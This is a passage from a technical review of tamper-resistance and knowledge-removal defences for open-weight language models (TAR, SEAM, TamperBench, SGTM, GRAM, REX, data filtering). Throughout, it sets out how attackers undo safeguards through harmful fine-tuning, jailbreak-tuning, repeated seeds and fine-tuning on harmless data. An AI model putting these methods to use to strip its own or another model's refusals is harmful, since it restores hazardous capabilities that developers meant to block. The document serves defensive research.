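which is positive when the cosine is negative, so the model gets worse at everything else as it gets better at the harmful task. The approximation holds only near the released weights, and the angle can change as training continues. SEAM also trains refusals and raises the loss on harmful answers. Kuo and colleagues found that SEAM and TAR generally made models worse at following ordinary instructions. *SDD* (2025) pursues the same aim by training the model to give fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests, so that undoing this habit is supposed to damage its general ability.

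Other methods, including DLR-Lock, try to make training itself harder, whatever data the attacker uses. One general way is to increase the curvature of the loss. Where the curvature in some direction is $\lambda$, a step size above $2/\lambda$ makes gradient descent overshoot and the error grow. Higher curvature therefore forces anyone using plain gradient descent to take smaller steps, and more of them. In principle, a developer can increase the curvature without changing the model's outputs, and so without reducing its accuracy. But this also makes the model harder for legitimate users to adapt, and adaptation is one of the main reasons for publishing weights. An attacker may also be able to rewrite the weights in a form that trains normally. Neither of the large 2026 evaluations described below includes DLR-Lock.

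### Small changes in the attack

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested TAR's released biology model and RepNoise, an earlier defence that pushes activations for harmful requests towards random noise. They mostly used the kinds of attack that each defence was claimed to resist. For TAR, they ran three attacks from the original paper with that paper's code, five times each with different random seeds. In the original results, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised accuracy on WMDP biology to about 45%. Those results fell within the range of the new runs, but the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the undefended model. An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result, so a defence that usually works offers little security here.

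Using a standard training program or a slightly different training schedule made the attacks more reliable. TAR had caused a huge spike in loss during the first few steps of fine-tuning, and Qi and colleagues suspect that the oversized updates that followed broke the model. Attacks that trained stably from the start largely recovered the lost accuracy. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their loss function to avoid a defence that worked only in the early steps, but TAR's protection still seems to have depended on those steps.

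Even the test format affected the score. An early version of the TAR model scored about 25% in the usual multiple-choice format, but over 45% when the same questions were asked as chat messages and a person or another model graded the full answers. The next version fixed this weakness but was too reluctant to answer harmless biology questions.

The most important finding for access control is that fine-tuning the TAR model on the texts it was supposed to retain restored most of its accuracy on WMDP biology. Those texts contained none of the restricted material, so the model recovered the knowledge rather than relearning it. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples had a similar effect on RepNoise. Kuo and colleagues later found that attacks involving no training also succeeded against TAR and SEAM.

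Qi and colleagues also criticised how the TAR paper summarised its tests. In the version they examined, 20 of the 28 attacks on the biology model were variations of fine-tuning on one dataset, and the main result was an average over all 28. An average is a poor measure of security because an attacker can pick the attack that works best. The version they examined claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while a later version, which cites the criticism, claims resistance to hundreds.

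### TamperBench

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common test for tamper resistance and applied it to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion parameters each. Five were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against tampering, including one with TAR. Of the nine attacks, two imitate harmless customisation, six fine-tune the model on harmful data, and one alters the model's internal activations without changing its weights.

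Hossain and colleagues used an automated search to try 40 settings for each pair of model and attack. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which rates answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. They then took the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. Without that limit, the search would have favoured some models that agree to harmful requests but are too damaged to help with them.

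Each model's score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. A form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with jailbreak techniques, averaged 0.84 and produced the highest score on 14 of the 21 models. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the parameters on harmful data averaged 0.82, and training only an adapter averaged 0.81. The other three kinds of harmful fine-tuning averaged between 0.76 and 0.79. Harmless customisation also raised scores.

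The ranking of models is less clear. Qwen 3 models trained further after pretraining resisted slightly better than their base versions, but for Llama 3 the base versions resisted better. Larger models did not appear safer. In preliminary tests with fewer attacks, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93.

Among the five hardened models, TAR's showed the clearest improvement, with a worst-case score 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. But before any attack, it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Failure to follow the answer format accounted for 8 points of that loss, and wrong answers accounted for the rest. The loss on this test was much larger than the 10.6 points reported in the original paper.

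Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models with 8 billion parameters each. On the two Llama models, CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.10, from 0.38–0.46 without a defence, and harmful fine-tuning still worked. Four other defences, including *SDD*, left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the three models. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

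These scores measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so TamperBench mainly tests hardened refusals. It did not include models that had never learned the dangerous material, such as those trained on filtered data. The main independent evidence on hardened unlearning is still the retest of TAR by Qi and colleagues.

### Why resistance erodes

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, argue that these failures have a common cause: the developer has to finalise the defence before release, while the attacker can decide afterwards how long to train. They surveyed fifteen defences and found that each prepares the model for a limited attack. Some protect against small disturbances to the weights or activations, and others scramble the harmful features present when the developer applies the defence. TAR prepares the model for a short simulated attack, and SEAM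 relies on a trained link between harmful and ordinary ability. Nothing maintains this protection once the attacker starts changing the weights, so enough training should overcome it.

The argument is easiest to make precise for a defence that holds under any change to the weights up to some distance $\rho$. If an attacker takes $T$ steps of size $\eta$ and the gradient is never longer than $G$, the weights move at most $\eta GT$. The protection is certain only while

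$$T\le\frac{\rho}{\eta G},$$

and the attacker chooses both $T$ and $\eta$. This shows when the guarantee ends, but the defence may continue to work for some time afterwards. TAR, for example, trained against attacks of 64 steps and still withstood some of 500. How quickly resistance fades is therefore a question for experiment.

Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences, including *SDD*, to four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They attacked each defended model at three learning rates, which set the size of the training steps, for three passes through the data. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 after the attack, and the undefended one scored 0.528.

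One defence, VAA, held on one model, Zephyr. VAA trains refusals to survive disturbances to the weights, and it kept Zephyr's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout. However, the defended model's general ability was much lower from the start, at 0.425 compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. On another model, Qwen 3, harmfulness under VAA rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. In that run the attacker got a more harmful but much less useful model, which is partly what a self-destructing defence is meant to achieve.

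The experiment supports the argument, but "more harmful in all 72 runs" is a weak criterion because the smallest increase was 0.022. The convergence on Llama 3.1 is better evidence. Each run used a single random seed, and all used the same harmful dataset, so the results do not show how much additional data an attacker would need. Zloczower and colleagues tested neither TAR nor SEAM. They acknowledge that three passes are a finite budget and that VAA on Zephyr might fail under a longer attack.

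### What a temporary obstacle is worth

Defenders of this work reply that a safeguard can be useful without being permanent. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and aim instead to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. Qi and colleagues compare this to the rating of household safes, some of which are certified to withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A developer could rate a model in a similar way by stating which attacks its safeguards can withstand and for how long. Even a weak safeguard might stop users from accidentally removing a model's refusals during harmless customisation.

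*SGT* (Shin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes one of the strongest recent claims of this kind, that attackers need significantly more data to undo its protection. The method, Safety Guidance Trigger, first searches for an input that steers the model towards safe responses. It then trains the model so that its internal features match those the trigger produces, even when the trigger is absent. This makes it harder to get the model to comply with unsafe requests, but restricted knowledge could still be in the weights. Neither TamperBench nor *A Few Steps Further* tested the method.

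The best independent result for a temporary defence comes from TamperBench's experiments with weaker attacks, which used at most 64 training steps and a small share of harmful data. Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of a defence called Booster against such an attack. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, tuning reduced harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 with Booster's default settings to 0.07. On a Llama model, it reduced harmfulness only from 0.56 to 0.41. Full-strength adapter training still raised harmfulness to at least 0.82 in every defended model in this experiment.

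Whether such a delay matters depends on how much time and money an attacker needs to overcome it. Papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but Casper and colleagues write that the best result confirmed by outside testers is several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Even thousands of steps, they add, may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. With open weights, one person can do the fine-tuning and share the altered model with everyone else. Thousands of models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards are already in circulation.

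Temporary resistance is more promising for a hosted fine-tuning service. If a defence reliably withstands 64 steps of fine-tuning, the provider could cap each customer's training at that number, as long as legitimate customers need no more.

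## Confining restricted knowledge to parts that can be removed

### Data filtering and its price

Researchers use data filtering as a baseline for other ways of removing knowledge, because fine-tuning cannot recover knowledge that a model never had. To filter the data, the developer runs a classifier over the training texts before pretraining and leaves out those it flags.

Each set of permissions needs its own filtered model. With four restricted subjects there are $2^4=16$ possible sets, so offering all of them would require pretraining and hosting 16 models.

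Filtering also depends on how accurate the labels are. Pretraining data is so large that developers have to label it with classifiers that need little compute, and these make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier that caught 98% of hazardous biology texts, but only 44% of the texts it flagged were hazardous, and filtering with it removed more than 8% of the training data. A more lenient classifier would keep more useful texts but also more hazardous ones. Labels for whole documents also miss restricted passages in documents about something else.

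Shilov and colleagues measured this trade-off by training models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the restricted subject. A weak filter dropped only the articles labelled as biology, while a strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. They report the results as a compute penalty, which is how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The penalty on biology was 95–96% with either filter. The penalty on the neighbouring subjects was 7% with the weak filter and 67% with the strict one, so the strict filter suppressed biology hardly any better while removing much of the model's knowledge of medicine and chemistry.

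### How gradient routing works

Gradient routing keeps the restricted texts in the training data but controls which parameters they change. The optimiser uses gradients to adjust each parameter so that the model predicts a text better. *Gradient Routing* (2024) multiplies these gradients by a mask that depends on the text's label. The mask's values are usually 1 or 0, and where the value is 0, the text does not change the parameter.

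Shilov and colleagues developed a version called SGTM (selective gradient masking). Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. In the Wikipedia model, SGTM reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in every layer for biology. These reserved parameters form the module. The label of a text determines how the model trains on it:

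| Text | Parameters active in the prediction | Parameters that learn from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled restricted | All | Module only |
| Labelled ordinary | All except the module | All except the module |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

During pretraining, the developer uses restricted texts to train only a removable module, and texts labelled as ordinary to train the rest of the network to work without it. Texts with uncertain labels train the whole network, including the module. After pretraining, the developer sets the module's parameters to zero.

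The original version of gradient routing masked the gradients of activations instead of parameters. This stops the training signal from reaching earlier layers, so it also disturbs parameters that were supposed to learn. When Shilov and colleagues used it to train a model on Wikipedia, the finished model was only about as good as a weakly filtered model a fifth of the way through training.

With the module deleted, SGTM had a compute penalty of 99% on biology, slightly more than either filter, and 38% on neighbouring subjects, between the two filters. On general knowledge, SGTM was about 5% worse than the unfiltered model, while the filtered models were 10–15% better because they had the same amount of training on fewer subjects. The researchers found a similar pattern when they restricted military history instead of biology.

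Access control also requires the model to be good at biology while the module is in place. With the standard version of SGTM, the penalty on biology was 85% even before the module was deleted, so an authorised biologist would have received a model that was poor at biology. Shilov and colleagues got a better balance with a larger module and looser masking, which let restricted texts also change some shared parameters. The penalty was then 30% with the module and 88% without it. They treat this as an early finding because their main aim was a single safe model.

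### How GRAM is built

GRAM makes this balance adjustable. Roland and colleagues keep a large MLP in every layer, called the core, and add a much smaller MLP for each restricted subject as its module. If $h_{\text{in}}$ is the input to this part of the layer, its output is

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the core, $E_2,\ldots,E_N$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is a switch set to 0 or 1. The core's switch $m_1$ is always 1. Setting a module's switch to 0 has the same effect on the output as deleting it. Attention and the other shared parameters are always active, and GRAM trains them along with the core.

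In GRAM, the label of the training text sets the switches during training, and the operator sets them afterwards. In a mixture-of-experts model, by contrast, the network learns to choose between small MLPs, called experts, for each token.

Three settings control the training:

- When the model trains on restricted text, the core and the matching module are both active. The module always learns from the text, and the core learns from it with probability $p_{\text{as}}$, called auxiliary spread.
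- When the model trains on ordinary text, the core is active and learns. With probability $p_{\text{cr}}$, called core robustness, one randomly chosen module is also active and learns too.
- The auxiliary factor $p_{\text{af}}$ sets how often training draws on each restricted subject. The developer can raise it for a subject with little text.

Roland and colleagues varied the first two settings in the model trained on children's stories. When $p_{\text{as}}$ was 0, the core never learned from restricted stories, and the compute ratio was 0.69 on removed topics, 0.88 on permitted ones and 0.90 on ordinary stories. When $p_{\text{as}}$ was 1, the ratios rose to 0.89, 1.04 and 0.97. The core learns useful general skills from restricted texts, but it also learns more about the restricted subject. The 800-million-parameter model used a value of 0.5, so about half of its restricted batches also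 changed the core.

The other probability, $p_{\text{cr}}$, keeps the core's performance from depending on which modules are on. When $p_{\text{cr}}$ was 0, the modules were never trained on ordinary text, and switching one on lowered the ratio for ordinary stories from 0.98 to 0.87. At 1, the core depended on an active module and scored 0.79 without one. Between 0.4 and 0.8, it scored about 0.93 with or without an active module.

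After training, the operator turns modules on or off according to each user's permissions. A virologist's request runs through the core and the virology module, while a request from the general public runs through the core alone. Someone cleared for both virology and cybersecurity gets both modules. One training run with four modules therefore covers all sixteen possible sets of permissions. An open-weight release would have to omit the restricted modules from the file.

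### How well the subjects separate

The story model had 26 million parameters and modules for four of the 48 topics. It did almost as well as the filtered models, with a compute ratio of 0.95 on permitted topics and 0.94 on ordinary stories, against their 0.96 on both. The researchers also gave it the opening of a story in which a boy wakes to a strange whirring sound. The model continued with a small glowing alien in the yard when the module for alien encounters was on, and with the boy seeing tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

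As the number of modules increased from 4 to 20, with the total amount of restricted text fixed, permitted topics stayed at about 0.9. Removed topics ranged from 0.65 to 0.74, rising somewhat as each module had less text to learn from.

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained the 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of ordinary web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. They prepared the ordinary scientific papers in the same way as the restricted ones. Otherwise, a model without the modules might have done badly on virology simply because it had never seen the layout of a paper.

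GRAM roughly matched the filtered models on ordinary, permitted and removed subjects, averaged over five sets of permissions. It needed only a single run, with the same computation as an ordinary model. Each active module made the MLPs about 10% larger. The operator also has to store all four modules, which together have about 197 million parameters, roughly a quarter of the original model's size.

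In the runs from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the researchers increased the training data along with model size and tested the version with only the virology module on. The compute ratio on the removed subjects fell as the models grew, for both GRAM and filtering. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on nuclear physics mainly by learning English, which ordinary text also teaches. In their account, larger models have already learned English, so more of their improvement comes from learning physics, which a filtered model cannot get elsewhere.

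The largest run, at 5 billion parameters, is less reliable than the others. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, so they could not measure random variation at those sizes. At 5 billion they also changed how gradients were summed, which made GRAM's virology score jump. Large training runs sum the gradients from several small batches before each update, and in the earlier GRAM runs this mixed some ordinary text into the modules' updates. Correcting the problem at 200 million parameters raised the ratio on permitted subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio on removed subjects at about 0.7. In the smaller runs, the researchers had compensated by sampling restricted text more often, and they kept this higher rate at 5 billion. The trend in how well GRAM serves authorised users is therefore less certain than the trend in removal.

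### Modules or adapters

A simpler design starts with one model trained on filtered data. The developer freezes it and trains a LoRA adapter for each restricted subject, mixing in some ordinary text. An authorised user gets the base model with the matching adapter, and everyone else gets the base model alone. In a realistic test on a model with 800 million parameters, this design did about as well as GRAM with the same training compute.

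The story experiment gave a more mixed result:

| Compute ratio in the story model | Ordinary stories | Permitted topics | Removed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Adapters on a filtered base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |

The adapters left less knowledge of the removed topics, but the base model was also weaker on ordinary stories, so part of the lower score is probably due to a weaker model rather than better removal.

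Adapters have an advantage over GRAM when the labels are correct, because deleting an adapter leaves a base model that never trained on the restricted texts. In GRAM, some restricted batches change the core, so the developer has to measure how much the core learned from them.

GRAM did better than adapters when a user needed several subjects at once. With all four modules on, it performed as well on virology as with the virology module alone, even though training never had more than one module active. Adding several adapters together made the model worse on every subject. A provider could train a separate adapter for each combination of subjects, but the number of combinations doubles with every new subject.

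The researchers do not know why GRAM combines subjects better, but the kind of part added does not explain the overall difference between the methods. In tests on models with 100 million parameters, Roland and colleagues used adapters as GRAM's modules and small MLPs as the parts added to a filtered base. Performance depended on how they trained the parts and hardly on which kind they used. GRAM trains its modules alongside the core throughout pretraining, whereas the other method trains the added parts after the base is finished.

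### Restricted texts without labels

If a filter misses a virology paper, the model trains on it as ordinary text, which updates all the shared parameters. In a model with a trained virology module, the same paper may mainly update the module, an effect researchers call absorption. This is probably because labelled papers have already made the module specialise in virology, so further papers on the subject mostly adjust the parameters that already handle it.

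Shilov and colleagues tested for this effect in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the restricted subject. They turned off all masking and measured the gradients that each language produced, relative to the size of the parameters. Spanish produced much larger gradients in the module than English did, and larger gradients there than in the rest of the network. But outside the module, the two languages produced gradients of similar size. The researchers suggest that the direction of the gradients must also matter, since size alone would not explain how little Spanish the rest of the network learned.

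To measure how much it did learn, they trained ordinary models on all the English stories and different amounts of Spanish, and recorded how good each became at Spanish. They then trained an SGTM model with 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, which came to 144 million tokens. After they deleted the module, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. They define leakage as the ratio of these numbers:

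$$\text{leakage}=\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.007.$$

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from every text the filter misses. SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

These figures may be too low. Deleting parameters can make a model assign extremely small probabilities to some words, which raises its loss without removing much knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other results by adjusting the output probabilities, but not when they measured leakage. English and Spanish are also easier to tell apart than virology and the rest of biology.

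Roland and colleagues tested absorption on their four realistic subjects by hiding half of all labels from a model with 400 million parameters. GRAM trained on the unlabelled text with every module active and learning, while filtering and the adapter method had to treat it as ordinary text. With the modules deleted, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the restricted subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. GRAM was slightly worse on ordinary text, at 0.96 against 0.99 for filtering.

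With complete labels, GRAM only approximates filtering with less compute, so this experiment is the best evidence that it can remove more than filtering does. But to get this result, the researchers had to shrink the modules from 10% of the size of an ordinary MLP to 1.25%. They tested the model only with every module off, so the experiment doesn't show how well such small modules would serve an authorised virologist. The missing labels were also random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss unusual texts, such as a restricted passage in an article on farming. These texts may be less likely to activate the right module.

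### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

SGTM and GRAM have to be in place before pretraining begins, so they cannot be applied to models that are already trained. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for trained mixture-of-experts models called REX, for "relocating into removable experts". Two of the three models used to test it have 256 experts in each layer, and a small component called the router picks eight of them for each token.

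REX adds eight new experts to every layer, in these steps:

1. Count how often the router picks each expert $i$ on restricted text and on ordinary text, and take the difference $\Delta_i=f_i^{\text{restricted}}-f_i^{\text{ordinary}}$.
2. Copy the eight experts with the largest difference. The copies become the removable experts, and REX weakens the originals by scaling down their parameters.
3. Continue training. Restricted text changes only the removable experts, ordinary text changes only the original ones, and both train the router. Attention and the other shared parameters stay frozen.
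4. Penalise the router for sending too little restricted text, or too much ordinary text, to the removable experts.
5. Delete the removable experts, then apply RMU to hide what remains.

Choosing experts by the difference in step 1 avoids copying those that are highly active on all text. Step 3 trains the model to predict ordinary text without the removable experts. The original experts are therefore still trained on general skills but no longer on the restricted subject, so they should gradually lose their knowledge of it.

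The training redirected restricted text to the removable experts, whose share of the router's weight on biology rose from 17–27% to 65–76%. To check that deleting these experts didn't just damage the model generally, Jin and colleagues deleted the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2, one of the three models. Its accuracy on WMDP biology stayed at about 79%, compared with 64.3% when they deleted the removable experts.

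Much of the knowledge stayed behind even so. The table gives accuracy on WMDP biology in per cent, where guessing gives 25%.

| Model | Original | REX, after deletion only | REX, after deletion and RMU | RMU alone on the original | REX after RMU, with the experts put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 62.9 | 32.4 | 41.6 | 80.8 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 64.3 | 29.6 | 33.3 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 70.2 | 33.6 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

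Relocation and deletion together removed about a sixth to a third of each model's margin over guessing. RMU, which mainly suppresses knowledge, accounted for most of the remaining drop. The restricted knowledge in a REX model without its removable experts is therefore best described as partly removed and partly suppressed. On cybersecurity, too, deletion alone lowered accuracy only from 51–59% to 43–48%, and RMU then lowered it to 26–29%.

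Jin and colleagues emphasise a larger effect on Qwen3.5, a drop of 48.4 points from 80.8% with the removable experts to 32.4% without them. RMU had already been applied to the rest of the network in both cases, so the comparison shows that the removable experts hold enough biology to restore an authorised user's access, but not that deleting them removes 48.4 points' worth of knowledge from the model.

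Restoring access also worked unevenly. With the experts back in place, Intern-S2 still scored more than 20 points below the original, although further training to follow instructions closed most of this gap. In REX, the developer puts the experts back before this training and deletes them again before release, so that any restricted knowledge the model picks up during it goes mainly into the experts.

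### Variants

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes NULLs, which isolate what a model learns from individual sources, such as single Wikipedia articles, rather than from whole subjects. This would be better suited to removing a text that its publisher has withdrawn than to controlling who can use a model to study virology. NULLs averaged 56.0% on four general tests, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size. However, both models were weak. On one test with two options per question, they scored only 51–53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so that test could hardly have revealed a loss of ability.

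The adapters in Jayaraman and colleagues' Permissioned LLMs do not need a base model trained on filtered data, so they suit private records better than subjects the base model has already learned, such as virology. Rauba and colleagues' least-privilege scheme does not give each subject its own parameters. Like GRAM's switches, it protects restricted knowledge only while the operator controls the complete weights.

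### Entangled subjects and other limits

A module can hold only what distinguishes a restricted subject from everything else the model learns. Virology shares much of its content with medicine and cell biology, which ordinary users need. Keeping that shared content in the core leaves part of virology there, while moving it to the module means ordinary users lose access to some medical knowledge. SGTM's 38% penalty on subjects close to biology is an example of this loss.

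In REX, Jin and colleagues compared a larger model, Intern-S2, after the full procedure with a copy that had only been through RMU. On MMLU's biology and health subjects, the REX model scored 68.2% and the RMU-only copy 85.8%, a difference that a medical student without clearance would notice. On all other subjects, they scored 83.2% and 84.2%.

Filtering has the same problem, and Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues ask in a summary of their work whether entanglement might make filtering itself impractical.

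Most of the evidence comes from small models. SGTM's largest had 254 million parameters and GRAM's had 5 billion. REX has worked on models with up to 35 billion parameters, but it leaves much more of the restricted knowledge in place before cleanup. The SGTM and GRAM results are also based entirely on loss. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for WMDP to be informative, and Roland and colleagues did not test whether removing the virology module made a model worse at any practical task. Loss usually predicts performance on such tasks, but a provider would want to know whether the remaining model could still help with the particular steps that the removal was meant to block.

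Roland and colleagues did not train their models to follow instructions or hold conversations, as companies do before release. They say such training could strengthen or erode the separation. A conversation about a patient, for example, might involve both general medicine and virology, and it isn't obvious which parameters should learn from it. The researchers also expect adding GRAM to a production system to take considerable work. They report that Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not applied GRAM to its production models.

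## How much fine-tuning brings removed knowledge back

Anyone with a model's weights and enough virology texts can teach it virology, even if the model has never seen the subject. A test of removal therefore has to measure how much text and training the attacker needs, and whether a filtered model would need as much. Researchers have run such tests on filtered models and on SGTM, GRAM and REX, the three methods that confine restricted knowledge to removable parts. The main experiments allowed the attacker between half a million and about 300 million tokens. Some attacks ran until the knowledge was back and others stopped after a fixed amount of training, so their headline results are not directly comparable.

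### SGTM and filtering on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues trained models of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, with biology as the restricted subject. To bring the removed knowledge back, their attack fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until its loss on biology fell to that of a model trained on the unfiltered data.

| How the model lost biology | Steps to regain it | Biology tokens used |
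|---|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM, with the module deleted | 350 | 92 million |

All four models trained on the same mixture, so the RMU model's sevenfold advantage probably came from biology knowledge still in its weights. The filtered models had to relearn most of the subject. The SGTM model relearned as slowly as the strictly filtered one, which is good evidence that deleting its module removed the knowledge.

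The attacker needed 92 million biology tokens, about two-thirds as many as the Wikipedia dataset contained. About 137 million of the dataset's 3.7 billion tokens (3.7%) were in biology articles. A rarer subject would probably take fewer tokens, because the unfiltered model would have learned less about it. Shilov and colleagues note that biology's share of their data is probably higher than a truly hazardous subject's share of a real training set.

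SGTM's resistance may also come partly from the model being weaker overall, since it did slightly worse than the filtered models on general knowledge and a weaker model may be slower to learn anything. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned earlier versions of the filtered models, saved when they were no better than SGTM on ordinary text. In this comparison, SGTM's loss matched the weakly filtered model's in the later stages of the attack. Although SGTM had looked better than strict filtering for the first 150 steps, it is safer to conclude only that it resists fine-tuning about as well as filtering does.

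### A larger filtered model and a longer attack

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on 6.9-billion-parameter models that they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They compiled a list of terms common in papers on dangerous biology. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final stage. Their weak filter used a classifier to readmit some documents in the final stage, and so dropped only 5% there. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

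O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text on the restricted subject, a collection of about 24,000 documents that the models went through twice. They ran the attack four times, twice changing all the parameters and twice training only an adapter, and averaged the results. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, which they describe as more than ten times the resistance of existing defences added after pretraining. Their main comparison was with circuit breaking, which, much like RMU, trains a model to scramble its activations on restricted text.

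The 10,000-step attack was about 3.3 times as large as the one on SGTM, measured in tokens on the restricted subject. It had far more steps because each of its steps covered only about 30,000 tokens, compared with more than 500,000 in the Wikipedia experiment.

The two attacks also ended differently, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped when their budget ran out. Their result is therefore a lower bound on what full relearning would take, and it doesn't mean that the filtered models learned nothing from 305 million tokens. Citing the study, Roland and colleagues warn that an attacker with far more data or computation than theirs should expect to recover part of the knowledge even from a filtered model.

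The attacker also used far less text than the filter had removed. If the dropped documents were of average length, the strong filter kept about 42 billion tokens out of the main part of pretraining, well over a hundred times as many as the attacker supplied. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because much of the filtered text was probably only loosely related to the restricted subject, while the attacker's documents were more focused on it. Even so, a larger collection might have recovered more of the removed knowledge.

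Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the public version of WMDP's biology test, so a model can raise its score by learning how such questions are written. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second test of 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On this test, the filtered models were at the level of guessing before the attack. Even the unfiltered model had modest knowledge, since the researchers had trained it only until it reached about 50% on the public test. The experiment shows how hard it is to regain that level, and a stronger model would have had more to regain.

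A second experiment better distinguishes recovering knowledge from relearning it. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with general encyclopedia text instead of the biology papers. The filtered models' scores on the restricted subject did not improve, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. This text contains little that could teach a model the subject, so the model with circuit breaking must have recovered knowledge that was still in its weights. TAR, the defence that trains against simulated attacks, failed similarly when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the protected model on harmless text.

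O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make relearning harder by teaching the model falsehoods. They had another model rewrite the papers with errors and mixed these versions into the final stage of pretraining. The resulting models seemed slightly slower to learn the true material, but the researchers found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because it familiarized them with the vocabulary and the style of the questions. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model may have made it slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, but no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and supplied relevant documents with each question.

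### GRAM's attacker and the effect of scale

The attacker in the GRAM experiments had much less data. In the tests on realistic subjects, Roland and colleagues gave the attacker 512 passages of 1,024 tokens for each removed subject, or about half a million tokens. The attacker could train on them many times, and the researchers kept the best result. For the model trained on children's stories, the attacker had only about 33,000 tokens per topic.

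In the story experiment, fine-tuning on this small sample raised the compute ratio on removed topics by 0.09 for both GRAM and filtering, compared with 0.14 for the unlearning method MaxEnt. The gain was about the same for two methods that start from a filtered model. The ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.77 for adapters, and from 0.72 to 0.81 for separate copies of the model, each fine-tuned on one topic. A gain of 0.08 or 0.09 is therefore roughly what a model can learn from the sample alone.

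GRAM's results at different settings fit this explanation. When restricted texts never changed the core, fine-tuning raised the ratio on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.78. When restricted texts always changed the core, fine-tuning raised it from 0.89 to 0.97. The gains were similar, so the final ratio depended mainly on how much the core had already learned. The second setting served authorised users best, but it let an attacker obtain a model almost as good on the removed topics as one trained on everything.

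Increasing the number of modules had a smaller effect. With 4 to 20 modules, the ratio on removed topics after the attack ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 and tended to rise with the number of modules.

The methods ranked similarly on the realistic subjects in the model with 800 million parameters. GRAM resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering and adapters did, but fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect.

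Roland and colleagues also report that resistance to fine-tuning improves as models grow from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Part of this improvement comes from the design of the test. They kept the attacker's sample at half a million tokens for every model, but increased the training data along with model size, including the text on each restricted subject. The sample therefore became a much smaller share of what the unfiltered reference model had read:

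| Model size (parameters) | Training text per restricted subject (tokens) | Attacker's sample as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 2.4 million | 22% |
| 200 million | 10 million | 5% |
| 800 million | 40 million | 1.3% |
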